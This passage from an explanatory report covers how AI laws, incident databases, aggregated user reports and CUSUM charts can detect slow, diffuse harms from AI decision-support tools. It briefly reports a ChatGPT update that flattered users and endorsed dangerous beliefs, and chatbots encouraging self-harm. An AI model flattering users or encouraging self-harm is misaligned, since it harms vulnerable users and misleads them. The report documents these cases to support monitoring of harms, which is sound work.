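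That should help people harmed by complicated software, but it helps less when the harm is diffuse. A woman whose cancer the clinic missed would first have to argue that a program can be defective even if it marks as many cancers as promised, perhaps because its maker should have foreseen that radiologists would stop searching. She would then have to address the 50% chance that the radiologists would have missed her cancer without the program. The directive doesn't compensate people for discrimination or financial loss alone, so it offers nothing to a suitable job applicant rejected by ten employers' software.

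American device rules are also triggered by events. Manufacturers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals and diagnostic clinics have ten working days to report these deaths and injuries. User error can count as a contribution, so a missed cancer might qualify, but only if someone suspects that the program played a part. The rules don't cover software that Congress exempted from the definition of a device.

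In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how users' behaviour affects it. Such measurements could detect changes in users' judgement and perhaps loss of skill, but the request doesn't require anyone to make them.

| Rule | Slow harm it could reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, incident reports (Article 73) | Errors that fall on one group, if they amount to illegal discrimination | Someone must first notice the pattern |
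| AI Act, monitoring (Article 72) | A gradual loss of accuracy, or uneven errors | Providers may measure only the software |
| AI Act, human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Automation bias | No duty to measure it |
| SB 53 | Almost none | Covers only catastrophes and a few severe events |
| Product Liability Directive | Physical or psychological injury to one person | Each claimant must link her own injury to a defect |
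| FDA device reports | Missed diagnoses | Someone must suspect the device |

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether reporting rules pick up the incidents they should. They developed eight criteria of their own, based on AI laws and on rules in fields such as public health and finance, and applied them to ten incidents.

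The criteria form a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is in scope, and whether it is one of a few emergencies, such as help with a biological weapon, that need action before anyone is hurt. The assessor then asks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether the cross-border damage is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that reveals a wider problem.

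Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", meaning they needed international coordination. Two were "alert" and three were "discard". The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as a state-backed cyberattack.

They worked less well for psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. No single conversation was severe enough to escalate, so the assessors used the root-cause criterion to group the conversations. Gomez and colleagues report that the grouped conversations reached the required severity overall, but not in any single category of harm on the scale they used, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgement.

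They conclude that current laws tend to miss incidents for four reasons. Most reporting triggers require confirmed harm, even for dangers that need action before then. Developers can't easily check some thresholds, such as a breach of fundamental rights, against their own data. The other two reasons matter more for decision support.

One gap is that the laws assess incidents case by case. SB 53 has no provision for adding small incidents together, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI would have helped in Britain's visa scandal, where the suspicious pattern was obvious across thousands of tests. It would help less at the hypothetical clinic, which has never logged its missed cancers as incidents and so has nothing to combine.

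Rules built around events also don't fit an ongoing harm with no clear start or end and no single incident. If a law makes such a harm reportable, the duty to report never ends and the reports soon become uninformative, but otherwise regulators never hear of it. A rule to report within 15 days of learning of an incident makes little sense when radiologists have searched scans slightly less carefully every month for two years.

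Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover particular kinds of risk, designed the criteria and did the scoring themselves. The study therefore shows how reporting rules can fail, but not how often they do. Most of the incidents involved chatbots, fake images, propaganda or hacking. The assessors discarded the incident closest to decision support, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, because existing laws exempt military AI.

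### Why counting incidents misleads

Public databases could in principle reveal patterns that case-by-case reports miss. But most of their entries come from news stories, so, as Mengesha and colleagues say, they overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English relative to chronic or diffuse harms.

A slow harm often enters the record only when it ends in a disaster. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a 14-year-old boy who talked to a companion chatbot for months before he died by suicide. Checking each message could have missed the danger, because the relationship could end in harm without any single message being dangerous. The case was recorded as an incident because the boy died and newspapers wrote about it. Other children may have formed similar attachments that did them less harm and never reached the news.

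Even a complete list of reports would not show whether a tool was becoming more dangerous, because the number of reports depends on exposure (how many times people use the tool) and the share of harms that people report, as well as on how likely each use is to do harm. Suppose people use a diagnostic tool a million times in its first year, one use in 1,000 does harm, and people report 2% of the harms. That produces 20 reports. The next year, people use an improved version three million times, and one use in 2,000 does harm. If people still report 2% of the harms, there are 30 reports, 50% more than the year before, even though each use is half as likely to do harm.

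*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared news-based incident counts with better records for self-driving cars, one of the few fields where such records exist. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and the number of miles driven. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12).

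Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by miles driven and found that the rate per million miles fell, while the raw count stayed almost flat. They attribute the incidents to growth in driving, not to greater danger, but the fall in the rate could be chance (p = 0.27). Their finding that news reports did not match collisions is stronger. Car crashes are much more visible than a missed diagnosis or a wrongly rejected job application, so news-based counts are probably even worse for decision support.

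Mengesha and colleagues propose that, before counting harms, an analyst specify who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm and over what period. For the clinic, the analyst might count, per year of screening, how many women whose scans the program left unmarked learn within two years that they had a visible cancer. The analyst then estimates the trends in harm and exposure separately. If both exposure and harm per use are rising, the problem needs urgent attention. If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, safeguards may be working. When the data can't support even a rough estimate, the analyst should say so and stop.

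Their own example shows how fragile such estimates can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from a few entries that each described many conversations, including one based on an OpenAI statement. One company's decision to publish a number can therefore affect the apparent trend more than a real change in harm to users.

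Hospitals can monitor harm better because they already count their patients, which lets them calculate rates. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker suggest calculating a separate rate of adverse outcomes for each version of the AI model and each workflow, with independent reviewers judging the cases. A combined rate could stay flat if a software update improved results while staff checked the AI's output less.

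### Adding up individual reports

Some harms are visible only to the people who suffer them. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies may be unable to detect diffuse effects using their own data. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose collecting individual reports about one AI system and analysing them together. Most AI incident databases instead collect news about many systems. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could collect the reports. For example, a hospital could ask doctors to report errors by software that writes up their appointments, and might learn that the software often gets medication schedules wrong.

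Informal complaints sometimes serve the same purpose. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained online that an update had made it flatter them and endorse dangerous beliefs, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. But that problem affected almost everyone and produced funny or shocking screenshots. An error that affects a small group in a dull way won't spread on social media.

An earlier paper, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), gives a statistical test for finding such a group. It compares the group's share of the reports with its share of the people who used the system. Suppose 40% of the women whom a screening service examines have dense breasts, and these women are at most 25% more likely than average to report a harm when it happens. Over-reporting alone could then raise their share of the reports to 50%. If their true share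 of the reports is higher than 50%, they suffer more harm than average.

The service will want to check after every new report, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. The test therefore requires a wide margin at first. If the service tests two groups and accepts a 5% chance of ever wrongly flagging either, one version of the test requires 71 of the first 100 reports to come from women with dense breasts before it flags them, or 567 of the first 1,000. The service can then check any number of times without exceeding the 5%.

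Dai and colleagues applied their method to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. Different versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021, before published studies confirmed that young men were the most affected. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and someone monitoring reports in real time would have had to pick it out from many.

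The method is seriously limited for decision support because people report only harms they notice. Unlike a man with chest pain after a vaccination, a job applicant wrongly rejected by software doesn't know that anything is wrong. Penda Health's safety reports in Nairobi had the same weakness. The test also compares groups with one another, so it will miss a tool that becomes equally harmful to everyone.

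An institution that knows its outcomes and who belongs to each group can compare error rates between groups without waiting for complaints. The July 2026 changes to the AI Act let more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary, must delete the data afterwards, and may not pass it to anyone else. The ban on sharing protects privacy but makes small groups harder to study, because one hospital may have too few patients from a group to calculate a reliable rate. Hospitals could probably still share totals. The changes also don't require organisations to look for bias in the AI they use.

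### Alarms for gradual change

Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a tolerance for standing conditions, as banks do for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and investigates when losses exceed an agreed level. A regulator could likewise ask for a report when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally, rather than each time the harm occurs.

They say that no AI framework uses this principle yet, but the EU's medical device rules already contain a version of it. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in minor incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. That rule could apply to AI sold as a medical device, though again only if someone records the minor incidents.

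A small decline can continue for months without any single month looking unusual. A CUSUM chart, the method the Japanese researchers used to follow their endoscopists, deals with this by adding up small shortfalls. Each week's total is

S = max(0, previous S + target − observed − slack)

The slack is a small shortfall that the chart ignores, and the total never goes below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't offset a later decline. Suppose endoscopists have always found adenomas in 28% of patients, and their hospital sets the slack at 1.5 points and the alarm at 10. After they start using an AI tool, their detection rate falls to an average of 25%.

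| Week | Observed rate | 28 − observed − 1.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 23% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 24% | 2.5 | 10.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in week seven, the same week it would come if the rate were exactly 25% every week. If the hospital does 100 examinations a week, the weekly rate typically varies by four or five points by chance, so even the 23% in week four looks ordinary.

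With 100 examinations a week, this chart would also give a false alarm by chance nearly twice a year. A company running it for 200 such hospitals would get about seven false alarms a week, and its staff would soon start ignoring them, as doctors do when they get too many alerts. Raising the alarm level to 20 would reduce false alarms to about one every three years at each hospital, but the chart would take about twice as long to detect a real decline.

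Collecting more data is better. With 400 examinations a week and the alarm threshold still at 10, false alarms would be decades apart, and a fall to 25% would trigger the alarm in about seven weeks.

Clinics must pool their data to detect a change in a rare outcome. The invented clinic screens about 50 women with cancer a year, so its decline means missing four cancers a year instead of two. But a clinic that averages two misses a year will miss four or more in about one year out of seven by chance. Across a hundred such clinics, missed cancers would rise from about 200 a year to 400, which chance can't explain. A single clinic would do better to monitor something more frequent, such as how long radiologists look at unmarked scans or how many planted cancers they find.

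### Missing baselines

A chart needs a target level to compare new results against, and the best time to measure that level is before the tool is introduced. A hospital that starts measuring two years after buying a tool may mistake an already reduced level for its normal one. OpenAI's figure of 500,000 users a week also lacks a baseline. Some people in any population of hundreds of millions will have risk factors for psychosis, so the figure doesn't show how many developed them because of ChatGPT.

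The target must also account for the patients' ages. The Polish doctors found adenomas much more often in patients aged 60 or over. At their rates, if the share of older patients fell from 60% to 45%, the overall detection rate would fall by about three percentage points even if the doctors performed just as well, and the chart would trigger an alarm. The hospital can prevent this by calculating each week's target from the ages of that week's patients.

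Updating the target too readily is also risky. Suppose the detection rate falls by one point a year and the hospital resets its target to the previous year's rate each January. The yearly shortfall is always smaller than the slack of 1.5, so the decline itself would never raise the total. After ten years, the rate would have fallen from 28% to 18%.

A trigger based on change can't detect a harm that was there from the start. Robodebt calculated debts wrongly from the beginning, and its error rate could have stayed steady for years. To catch such cases, a regulator also needs to set a fixed limit on how much harm is acceptable and occasionally check individual decisions against the right answer.

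### Who holds the data, and who gets watched?

The information needed to detect a slow harm is often split among several organisations. The maker of the clinic's program knows which scans the program marked, the clinic knows whom its radiologists recalled, and a cancer registry learns later who had cancer. None of them alone can calculate the rate of missed cancers. In hiring, competing employers hold the records of a rejected applicant's other rejections. The pymetrics researchers could study repeated rejections because one company supplied software to all 156 employers.

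Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because AI developers often see the first signs of danger but have the least reason to report them. Institutions that use decision support tools often have the same conflict of interest. A hospital that measures its missed cancers, for example, creates evidence for lawsuits. Mandatory reporting also achieves little if nobody combines the reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports of serious incidents under the AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has a duty to combine or publish them.

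A registry or regulator could link the records instead, but combining medical files, job applications or chatbot conversations creates a privacy risk. Removing names isn't always enough, because a rare disease and a postcode may identify someone. Clinics can often send weekly totals for a chart of missed cancers and keep the individual records themselves. But if the chart shows a possible problem, investigators have to go back to each clinic to find out which patients were affected.

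Monitoring people's work can also do harm. A clinic could use the time radiologists spend on unmarked scans to detect that they are checking less, but a manager could use the same figures to push slow radiologists to work faster. Radiologists who know they are being timed can leave a scan open while they answer email. The recorded times would then rise without any improvement in the search, and the clinic would lose one of its few early warnings.

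One safeguard is to report results only for a whole department and keep them out of pay and promotion decisions. International rules for investigating aviation accidents and near misses follow a similar no-blame principle. But a department's average can hide one radiologist who now misses most cancers the software doesn't mark. A clinic could let each radiologist see her own results privately and agree with staff in advance on when a serious lapse would lead to retraining.

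When an alarm sounds, the clinic still won't know the cause. The patients may have changed, the program may have got worse, or the radiologists may be searching less carefully, and each needs a different response. The clinic can check the program on old scans within a day and test its radiologists without the program within a week. If neither test explains the decline, the clinic may need a randomised comparison. It should decide before any alarm who has the authority to switch the program off during the investigation.
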